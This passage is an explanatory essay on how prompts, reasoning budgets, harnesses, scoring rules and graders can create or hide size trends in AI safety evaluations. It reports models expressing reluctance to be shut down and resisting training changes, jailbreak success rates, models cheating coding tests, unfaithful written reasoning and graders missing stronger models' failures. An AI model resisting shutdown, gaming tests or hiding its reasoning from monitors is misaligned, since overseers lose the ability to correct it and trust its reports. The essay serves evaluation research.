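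Errors in the answer key could also contribute. The calculation treats every official answer as correct, so a model that consistently gives the right answer when the key is wrong will appear to make the same mistake on every run. As models improve, these apparent mistakes could make up a growing share of their remaining errors on easy questions, which would make the models look more coherent for a reason unrelated to their behaviour.

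In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objects to how the paper presented its size results. He points out that Gemma 3's incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. He also argues that the incoherence ratio is a weak indicator of danger, because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" by this definition but would hardly ever fail.

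Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that two of the three settings in its summary of the size results show a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. One is a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 entities, including animals, famous humans and companies, by either intelligence or coherence. The other uses tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, that learned to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. In those models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. This result isolates the effect of size, but only on one artificial task. The third setting is the Qwen3 comparison, where whether incoherence rises or falls with size depends on task difficulty. This comparison deserves the most weight in a claim about today's language models.

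The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Sohl-Dickstein describes the link between incoherence and model size as complex and the link with reasoning length as "extremely robust", and RobertM's complaints are mostly about size and interpretation. The researchers revised their blog post to clarify that incoherence is separate from the amount of error, and the revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence".

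Researchers disagree about what the results imply for future systems. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of very capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But bias in these tests includes any consistent mistake, such as one caused by a gap in the model's knowledge, so low bias on science questions is weak evidence about goals. Variance may also need to be subdivided. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that it combines failures with different causes and remedies.

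### An interaction that could have several causes

The study also plots the accuracy of Qwen3's base, chat and reasoning versions against size. Accuracy rises faster with size among the reasoning models than among the chat models. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as a multiplicative interaction, meaning that reinforcement learning helps more in larger models.

The reasoning models differ from the base and chat models in more than reinforcement learning. The researchers scored the base and chat models by the probability each model gave to each option, without letting it write anything, while the reasoning models could think first. Larger models might make better use of the extra tokens, which could explain some of the steeper slope. The smaller models also involved distillation, so the label "reinforcement learning" fits some points on the line better than others. Testing the same reasoning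 models with reasoning switched on and off would show how much of the steeper slope depends on the extra tokens. Separating reinforcement learning from distillation would take new training runs.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

Gema and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Hot Mess*, had already compared reasoning lengths set by the researchers with lengths the model reached without a set budget. In the controlled tests, they used instructions to vary the reasoning budget and ran each condition three times. In the natural tests, they mentioned no budget, sampled five answers to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

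One trivial type of question stated that you have an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. For DeepSeek's R1, the result depended on how reasoning length was varied. With five distracting statements, when R1 chose its own reasoning length, its accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Changing its reasoning budget produced no such fall. The trend at natural lengths probably reflects runs in which the distractions had already confused the model.

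The same contrast appeared in logic puzzles. All nine models did worse on their longer natural answers, but several did better with larger reasoning budgets. Longer reasoning can still hurt performance in a controlled test, as it did for Claude Opus 4, but ranking natural answers by length makes the problem look more widespread.

Longer reasoning also doesn't have the same effect as more parameters. Gema and colleagues tested longer reasoning on an older collection of tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and found that it caused little decline. Researchers therefore can't infer the effect of reasoning length from a known trend with model size, even when both involve more compute.

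For safety, they used 15 sets of questions from the 2022 Anthropic study. The best-known result concerns whether a model accepts being switched off.

| Model | Accepting answers, shorter reasoning | Accepting answers, longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 71% | about 72% |

With a large budget, Sonnet 4 often expressed reluctance about being shut down, while also questioning whether the feeling was real. The 13-point fall is a budget effect, since the weights stayed the same. But the researchers focused on this set because its trends were clear, and results for most of the other sets were flat or noisy. With so many combinations of models and questions, a few clear trends could appear by chance. The models were also choosing between two statements about their feelings, and their choices may not predict what they would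 do if someone tried to shut them down.

On some questions about accepting changes to a model's training, several models became less cooperative when reasoning was switched on, then changed little as the reasoning budget grew. Comparing only "off" with "high" would make the whole change look like an effect of length. Including a low budget shows that most of the change comes from switching reasoning on.

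### Longer reasoning and harmful requests

Studies of harmful requests disagree about whether more reasoning makes responses safer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines fragments scattered across a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 7% to 60% to 76% across three increasing levels of reasoning effort. The rate at which the model combined the fragments without recognising the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%.

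*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports the opposite for DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell at every size as the researchers cut the reasoning limit from 1,024 tokens to none. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its requests more heavily, the rate stayed high until the limit was close to zero and then dropped sharply. Some of the fall might reflect lost ability, because a model that cannot reason before answering may write a less useful answer to a harmful request.

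The type of request could explain much of the conflict. Reasoning helps when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. When the harm is obvious, extra reasoning adds less and may lead the model to justify complying. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) supports part of this account. Once a short opening stretch of reasoning was fixed, the continuations tended to follow its lean toward refusal or compliance, so thinking did little to improve the final decision. That would also explain why shortening the reasoning hardly affected WildJailbreak results until almost none was left.

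The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) classified each sentence of models' reasoning by whether it concerned safety. The proportion of safety sentences was higher in refusals than in successful attacks, and it fell as attacks became more complex. This evidence is again observational. A model that is already going to refuse will write more about safety, so the result doesn't show that adding such sentences would make it refuse.

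The effect of reasoning can also depend on model size. In the Huawei team's Qwen3 results, turning reasoning on raised attack success by 8.1 points more at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion. So researchers comparing sizes should test every model at several reasoning budgets, including no reasoning where the model allows it, and plot a separate size trend for each budget.

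## Prompts, examples and test settings that favour some sizes

When researchers test a model, they choose the reasoning budget, the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, the form of the answer, and the software that passes messages to and from the model. These choices are together called elicitation. A prompt that suits one size of model may not suit another, so giving every model the same prompt may not make the comparison fair.

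Suppose a test asks for a single letter, A or B, and two models both choose the safe option in 80% of the answers where they give a letter. The 1-billion-parameter model gives a letter on only 60% of questions, while the 10-billion-parameter model does so on 98%. If the researcher counts everything except a safe letter as a failure, the scores are 0.60 × 80% = 48% and 0.98 × 80% = 78%. The larger model appears 30 points safer only because it follows the answer format more often.

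Larger models can also pick up cues that smaller ones miss. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters a prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet larger models with the prompt tended to do better on a harmlessness test. Without the prompt, the models' text became more toxic (abusive or hateful) as size increased, but with the prompt, toxicity appeared to fall with size. On coding tests, the prompt made small models worse but improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

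### The same prompt or the best prompt

The table gives invented rates of safe answers for two models under three prompts.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| One worked example | 74% | 80% | +6 points |
| Instruction to reason first | 60% | 86% | +26 points |
| Average of the three | 68% | 76% | +8 points |
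| Best prompt for each model | 74% | 86% | +12 points |
| Worst prompt for each model | 60% | 62% | +2 points |

If a company already uses the third prompt, the last four rows are four different estimands. The company needs the 26 to choose a model for that prompt. Someone interested in ordinary users, who phrase things in many ways, needs the average. A developer who will tune the prompt for whichever model it releases needs the comparison of best prompts, and someone worried about users who search for a wording that gets past a model's safeguards needs the comparison of worst prompts.

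A study that uses the best prompt it finds for each model has to try the same number of prompts on each, because the highest score is partly luck. If all the prompts are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of ten will look about 3.1 points better than it is, and the best of three about 1.7. A team that tries ten prompts on its large model and three on its small one therefore gives the large one a spurious advantage of about 1.4 points. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes this bias.

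### TruthfulQA and its reversal

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, including one about what happens if you smash a mirror. They reported that the largest models were generally the least truthful. Their default prompt included ordinary trivia questions with answers. For the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, they also tried prompts that encouraged or discouraged truthful answers.

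| GPT-3 size and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, default | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion, default | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion, default | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion, default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, "harmful" | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Under the default prompt, the share of true answers was 16.6 points lower for the largest model than for the smallest. Changing the prompt shifted the largest model's share by 45.6 points. Much of the gain from the "helpful" prompt came from noncommittal answers such as "I have no comment", which the test counts as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 points.

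The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues tested 437 of the questions on it, under the default prompt, and dropped any that it consistently got right. On the other 380, the average truth score fell from 0.378 at the smallest size to 0.284 at the largest, compared with a fall from 0.330 to 0.209 on the full set. On those 380, the 175-billion-parameter model also did slightly better than the 6.7-billion one. So the selection exaggerated the decline but doesn't explain all of it. GPT-Neo/J, an open model family that wasn't used to select questions, also became less truthful with size.

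Lin and colleagues ran the "helpful" prompt at only one size, so their results can't show whether it would change the trend. Askell and colleagues tested models of several sizes. They trained each model to give the same probabilities without the 14 conversations as it had given with them, then ran the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Among the largest models, accuracy rose with size after this training. The same models without it showed the original decline, as Lin and colleagues noted in a later appendix. The improvement was modest, and I take it as evidence about the direction of the trend, not as evidence that the prompt had made these models truthful.

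### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none won a higher prize. In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence containing a typo, and larger models tended to correct the typo.

In two of the 11 tasks, the organisers blamed the worked examples in the prompt. One task showed a series of bets in which the sensible ones happened to win and the foolish ones lost, then asked about a bet that broke this pattern. A model able to infer a rule from the examples could infer the wrong one. The contest also tested some of Anthropic's chat models without the conversation format they had been trained on, which McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the results.

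Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. With the original prompts, performance got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that medium-sized models are good enough to do an easier, misleading version of the task, while large ones can ignore it. On many of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

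Adding one worked example made three of the four remaining tasks U-shaped, with performance falling and then rising as model size increased, and made the fourth flat. When the examples also included written reasoning, performance rose with size on four tasks. On one of those, the rise came largely from the smaller models doing worse than with a plain example, while the largest gained only about 6 points. Reasoning also changed the scoring, because models now had to write their answer after a set phrase, and a small model could lose marks if it didn't.

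The PaLM models differed in training as well as size. The smallest was trained on 40 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 1.4, a ratio inferred from its compute figure. Even so, the follow-up is strong evidence against assuming that a downward trend will continue in larger models or hold with other prompts. McKenzie and colleagues add that performance can also improve with size at first and then decline.

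### Formatting, and whether large models mind it less

Even changes that leave the meaning of a prompt alone can matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the separators, capital letters, spacing and numbering in prompts for 53 tasks. They defined the spread as the highest score across formats minus the lowest:

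spread = max m(pᵢ) − min m(pᵢ)

where m(pᵢ) is the model's score with format pᵢ. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and on one task the format changed the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 76 points. Neither larger models nor more worked examples nor supervised fine-tuning on instructions removed the problem.

Formatting could also reverse a comparison of sizes, which a researcher who tried only one format would not see. With the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, when one led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14.1% of the time. In about three-quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

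Later studies disagree about whether prompt sensitivity falls as models get larger. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that it falls systematically with size within a model series, that chat models are less sensitive than base models, and that a single worked example reduces sensitivity substantially. In *Promptception* (2025), which tested models that read images, a 1-billion-parameter model was highly sensitive, but models with 8 and 38 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that sensitivity fell from 7.1 points in the 7-billion Qwen2.5-VL model to 2.6 in the 32-billion one, but rose from 3.9 in a smaller Gemma 3 model to 5.9 in the 27-billion one. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a slight rise in the standard deviation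 across prompts for Llama 2's chat models, from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion.

Some of this disagreement may arise because scores have a minimum and a maximum. When a model gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right, its score has little room to vary, so sensitivity can rise simply because a larger model's score has moved towards the middle. The part of the prompt that researchers change may matter too. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measured how far changing a prompt shifts a model's internal representation of it. In two model series, changes in the second half of the prompt template had more effect on smaller models, and changes in the first half had more effect on larger ones.

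Some results change little when the prompt changes. In *EconEvals* (2025), the choice among six large models explained 97.9% of the variation in a test of patience, and small prompt changes explained 0.31%. In the sycophancy dispute, restoring a missing phrase made little difference. But published trends in formatting noise conflict, so a researcher can't assume that it is equal across model sizes or that it disappears in the largest models.

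### One set-up, opposite effects

Many products wrap a model in a scaffold, software that breaks up tasks, calls the model several times or gives it tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models' safety scores stay the same when they run inside one. Gringras registered his plan in advance, then tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses (an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave 62,808). To check that the results didn't depend on one way of analysing the data, he repeated the analysis under 18 combinations of analysis choices, and under 384 in a broader exploratory check.

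On average across models and tests, two of the scaffolds lowered safety by 0.8 points each, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. On sycophancy, two large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the average.

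| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |

The average for these two models rises only from 30% to 31%, while the gap between them shrinks from 38 points to 2.4 points. A trend across several models could flatten in the same way when their developers put them into products.

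Map-reduce usually removed the lettered options before passing the question to the copies, so they answered an open-ended question rather than a multiple-choice one. In a separate experiment, switching the same questions between these formats changed most scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording alone.

The six models come from different companies, so the study isn't a test of size. The author built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and asks for an independent replication. The map-reduce result held when he left Opus out.

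### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Test settings can greatly change a current model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a capability test that measures how well a system works out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one test harness (the software that runs the test) and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results were published on the same day.

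The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as a comparison of models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's own tools. These are the "same prompt" and "best effort" estimands, respectively.

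| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points under the Standard harness but less than 1 under the other, where scores are already close to the ceiling. A study of reasoning effort would therefore find a large effect or almost none, depending on the harness.

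The two questions are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but the like-for-like gain is 55. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised Sol's scores.

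### Testing several prompts at every size

The researcher can list the parts of the prompt that can vary without changing its meaning, then draw at least ten combinations at random and test every model size on the same ones. The researcher should report the average, lowest and highest scores for each size. This need not cost much. Sclar and colleagues' method, which uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, covered 320 formats on GPT-3.5 for under $10 per task.

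Using the same prompt formats for every size also lets the researcher subtract one size's score from another's within each format. In the invented table, the three differences are −8, +6 and +26. Their standard deviation is about 17, so the standard error of the average is 17/√3, or roughly 10 points, and an average gain of 8 could easily be chance. With that much variation, reducing the standard error to 3 would take about 33 prompts. This calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those people might use, and three prompts picked because the researcher likes them are not a random sample.

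Before interpreting a safety score, the researcher should check that each model can handle the format on harmless items. If the test asks for a letter, the check might ask which of two lettered options is a fruit. Lin and colleagues did something similar by changing one to three words in each of a set of TruthfulQA questions to turn them into ordinary trivia. Larger models answered these more truthfully, so they had no trouble with the form of the question. If a small model fails the check, the researcher can find a format that every size can follow or leave that size out of the trend. With a scaffold, it also helps to read the text that reaches the model, which is how Gringras found the missing options.

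Prompts should also vary in how much they look like a test. Askell and colleagues' results suggest that larger models are better at recognising what a prompt implies, so they may also be better at recognising an evaluation. A researcher can write each item twice, once with clear signs of a test, such as lettered options or a placeholder company name, and once as a message a real user might send. Suppose a small model behaves safely on 80% of the test-like versions and 79% of the realistic ones, while a large model does so on 92% and 81%. The gain with size is then 12 points on the test-like versions but only 2 on the realistic ones.

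## Scoring rules that create or hide a trend

Researchers have to turn the models' replies into numbers. Two researchers who score the same replies by different rules can report opposite trends with model size, even if the prompts were fair and the models were well chosen.

### All-or-nothing scores

Suppose a model carries out a 20-step task, such as reorganising a company's files, and the researcher counts the task as safe only if every step is safe. If each step is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole task is safe with probability *p*²⁰.

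| Safe steps | Tasks safe at every step | Unsafe steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

If these were three models of increasing size, a graph of safe steps would rise by 9 points and a graph of safe tasks by 70.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this effect explains many reports of "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and then appear suddenly in large ones. For illustration, they assumed that prediction error falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows. The probability of getting one token right is then

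p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one. If an answer has *L* tokens and all of them must be right, accuracy is roughly p(N)^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested how scoring rules affect apparent trends in arithmetic, using four sizes of GPT-3. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump in the largest model. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. Small tests had made the jump look sharper, because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. With more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent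 abilities.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports several replies from critics. Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. The same is true of some safety questions. If one unsafe step deletes a company's files, the owner needs to know how many tasks are safe from start to finish, so the steep curve is the right one to show. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the account doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

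Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption isn't true, and in safety tests it could be badly wrong. If a model either notices the danger in a task and behaves well throughout, or misses it and behaves badly throughout, then 90% safe steps means 90% safe tasks. Researchers should therefore measure both rates instead of calculating one from the other.

All-or-nothing scoring can also hide a trend. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time against one model and 10% of the time against another, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 99.4% for the first model and 99.997% for the second. A study that records only whether any attempt succeeded would find almost no difference between them.

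### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps remain when researchers replace the all-or-nothing score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly pretrained models on English and Chinese exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after prediction error fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Those jumps are harder to attribute to a scoring threshold, but they concern the text that small models write, not safety. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and it is still unclear which ones reflect a change in how a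 model works internally.

A smoother score may also be hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem in multiple-choice tests to the probabilities of the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the safe option a probability of 0.30 and each of the other three about 0.23, so it chooses the safe one. A larger model might give the safe option 0.40 and one unsafe option 0.45, so it chooses the unsafe one. The probability of the safe answer has risen, but the score has fallen from 1 to 0. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options. To forecast such a score, researchers have to record the probability of every option at every model size.

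*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking an apparent jump with a continuous score where possible, at separate levels of difficulty, with different prompts and without worked examples. A sudden change in safety that still appears in those checks deserves more weight than one that appears only under a pass mark.

### Ability inside a harm score

Many harm scores combine a model's willingness to help with the quality of its help. Suppose two models each comply with half of all harmful requests, but the usefulness of their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2 for the small model and 0.8 for the large one. A score that multiplies the two gives

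0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

The larger model scores four times as high although its willingness to help is no higher. If its developer halved that willingness to 0.25, the model would still score 0.20, twice the small model's score. The product is needed to estimate how much damage a model could do, but judging whether safety training works equally well at both sizes requires the willingness alone.

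Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a success creates the opposite problem. *StrongREJECT* (2024), which introduced a set of harmful requests and a grader, found that earlier graders often overstated how well jailbreaks worked because they counted vague or useless answers as successes. Its grader gives refusals zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are. Many jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also make its answers worse. If a small model agrees to everything but writes nonsense, the older graders would rate it very dangerous, while the StrongREJECT grader would rate it almost harmless. A study can avoid the problem by reporting the refusal rate and the quality of the remaining answers separately for each model size.

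Honesty scores can have the same flaw, since a false statement may be either a lie or a mistake. *MASK* (2025) separates the two by first asking a model neutrally what it believes, then pressuring it to say something else. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is correct. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

Scoring only whether answers are true can make more accurate beliefs look like greater honesty. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a small model's beliefs are right 60% of the time and a large model's 90%, and that both contradict their beliefs 30% of the time. The small model gives the true answer on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of questions, including those where it lies about a mistaken belief. The large model does so on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. Truthfulness rises by 12 percentage points while honesty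 stays the same. Honesty can be separated from accuracy only where a model has a settled belief to contradict, so a study should also report how often that is the case at each size.

Both of these tests separate ability from safety within the score itself, which is more direct than adjusting for a capability score afterwards.

### Does written reasoning become less faithful?

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Supervisors who read the reasoning to check for bad intentions depend on its faithfulness. Researchers have variously reported that faithfulness falls, rises or barely changes as models get larger, and much of the disagreement comes from how they score it.

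Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not relied on the reasoning. To compare Anthropic chat models of different sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, they instead measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which takes less compute. A high rate counts as unfaithful. On six of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often, so faithfulness seemed to rise up to that size and then fall.

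A model's accuracy limits what this score can show. On a set of easy science questions, the 175-billion-parameter model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. It must have been right both times on at least 92% of the questions, so it could have changed its answer on at most 8%, however faithful its reasoning was. There was no such limit on algebra problems, where it was right 28% of the time without reasoning and 43% with it. A model will therefore look unfaithful on a test that is easy for it. Lanham and colleagues suspected something similar, and found that models kept their answers more often on easier addition problems. They also noted that they had no independent way to know how the models really reasoned.

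The score has a different flaw for small models. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with the open model families Llama 2, FLAN-T5 (with the related FLAN-UL2) and preference-trained versions of Pythia. On one set of science questions, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning 99.8% of the time, so it looked almost completely unfaithful. But it was right only about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers shuffled the options between the two conditions, it gave the same answer only 23% of the time, which suggests it had been picking the same letter whatever the question.

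The tiny model also scored 100% on TruthfulQA because of that habit, since the correct answer was always A in the original order. The 2.8-billion-parameter version scored 10.8%. When the options were shuffled, the tiny model scored 26%, so the original scores are misleading as evidence that truthfulness collapses with size.

To correct for a preference for certain letters, Bentham and colleagues divided the original score by a second rate:

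normalised score = same answer with and without reasoning ÷ same letter after shuffling the options

Normalising the score flattened the pattern in Pythia, but larger Llama 2 models still scored as less faithful. Across models and tests, accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the original score and 74% in the normalised one, with more accurate models scoring as less faithful. The researchers concluded that the score is a poor measure of faithfulness.

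The correction itself could produce part of that correlation. Take two invented models on questions with four options:

| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | about 25% | about 4 |

The accurate model keeps choosing the correct answer when its letter changes, so it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time. Dividing by that smaller number makes the model look four times as unfaithful. The R² of 0.74 is therefore good evidence that the normalised score depends on ability, but weak evidence that more accurate models have less faithful reasoning.

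### A task that needs the reasoning

A different task can produce the opposite trend. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked models to track four letters as they were swapped between boxes, writing down every letter's position after each swap. She then replaced one of these written states with a wrong one and checked whether the model's final answer followed from the edited state. Qwen3 models followed the edit 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% at 14 billion. At 4 billion parameters and above, base and chat versions of the same size differed little.

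The two results are compatible. Without writing the steps, no model did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps, so the larger models had to use the written steps. On the easier questions in the 2023 study, a large model could often answer without writing anything. A claim about size and faithfulness therefore has to include how hard the task is for the models tested.

Ability also affects the new score. Across all 25 models, the rate of following the edit correlated at 0.99 with the rate of getting the original steps right. When Xin kept only problems where a model's own steps were right up to the edit, Qwen3's rate of following the edit still rose, from about 40% to nearly 100%.

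That restriction solves only part of the problem, because this score is also all-or-nothing. A model counts as following the edit only if it also carries out every remaining swap correctly, and some problems have 24 swaps. On 77% of the edited problems, the smallest Qwen3 base model wrote a wrong sequence that matched neither the edit nor the original problem, as it would if it used the edited state and then made a mistake. Scoring only the first swap after the edit would test small models more fairly.

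### Checking the score against human judgement

None of these comparisons shows whether people would agree with the scores. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) checked a related score against human labels. The score measures how much the probability of the final answer changes when each reasoning step is removed in turn, and a larger change counts as more faithful.

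When the model's answer was correct, this score tended to be higher for unfaithful reasoning. In comparisons between one faithful and one unfaithful piece of reasoning, the faithful one scored higher only 33.3% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. When the answer was wrong, the figure was 47.0%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem itself can work out a missing step again, so removing the step changes little, whereas a model justifying an answer it was given may depend more closely on the exact text.

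The score would be especially misleading in a study of model size if larger models gave more correct answers, because it points the wrong way on the reasoning behind those answers. The researchers didn't test this. They used one labelled collection and compared two models of similar size, and the people labelling the reasoning could probably see whether each answer was correct. The researchers found the same reversal in a separate experiment that used hints instead of human labels, but they caution that its design favours their explanation.

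### When the grader misses more in larger models

Many studies use a language model as the grader, and keeping the same grader for every size may seem fair. But a stronger model may write more convincing excuses or make subtler mistakes, which the grader could miss. Suppose that a small and a large model both give unsafe answers 20% of the time. The grader catches 90% of the small model's failures but only 60% of the large one's, and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers from either. It would report

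0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22% for the small model

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 16% for the large model

The larger model appears 6 points safer, although the two are equally unsafe. If people label a random sample of answers at each size, the researcher can estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

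For the large model, this gives (0.16 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20. Checking the grader only on the small model's answers would not remove the false improvement.

Angdembay and colleagues provide some evidence that a grader's skill varies with what it is grading. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether reasoning was faithful, and it ranked an unfaithful example above a faithful one 83.0% of the time when the answers were correct, but only 67.9% when they were wrong. They didn't test whether the grader also does worse on stronger models, so each study has to check for that plausible risk.

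*Lie to Me* (2026) used a Claude Sonnet model to judge the faithfulness of 12 reasoning models and found almost no relationship between faithfulness and the number of parameters active for each token (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, so training probably matters a great deal. But if the judge missed more unfaithful reasoning in some models than in others, its errors could hide a trend with scale or create some of the differences between models.

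### How to score cheating

Some runs don't fit neatly into success or failure. A model may pass a coding test by finding the expected answers instead of writing a working program. Suppose a small and a large model each make 100 attempts:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 50 | 45 |
| Cheated | 2 | 35 |
| Failed | 48 | 20 |
| Success rate if cheating counts as failure | 50% | 45% |
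| Success rate if cheating runs are left out | 51% | 69% |
| Success rate if cheating counts as success | 52% | 80% |

The large model is worse than the small one under the first rule and far better under the other two.

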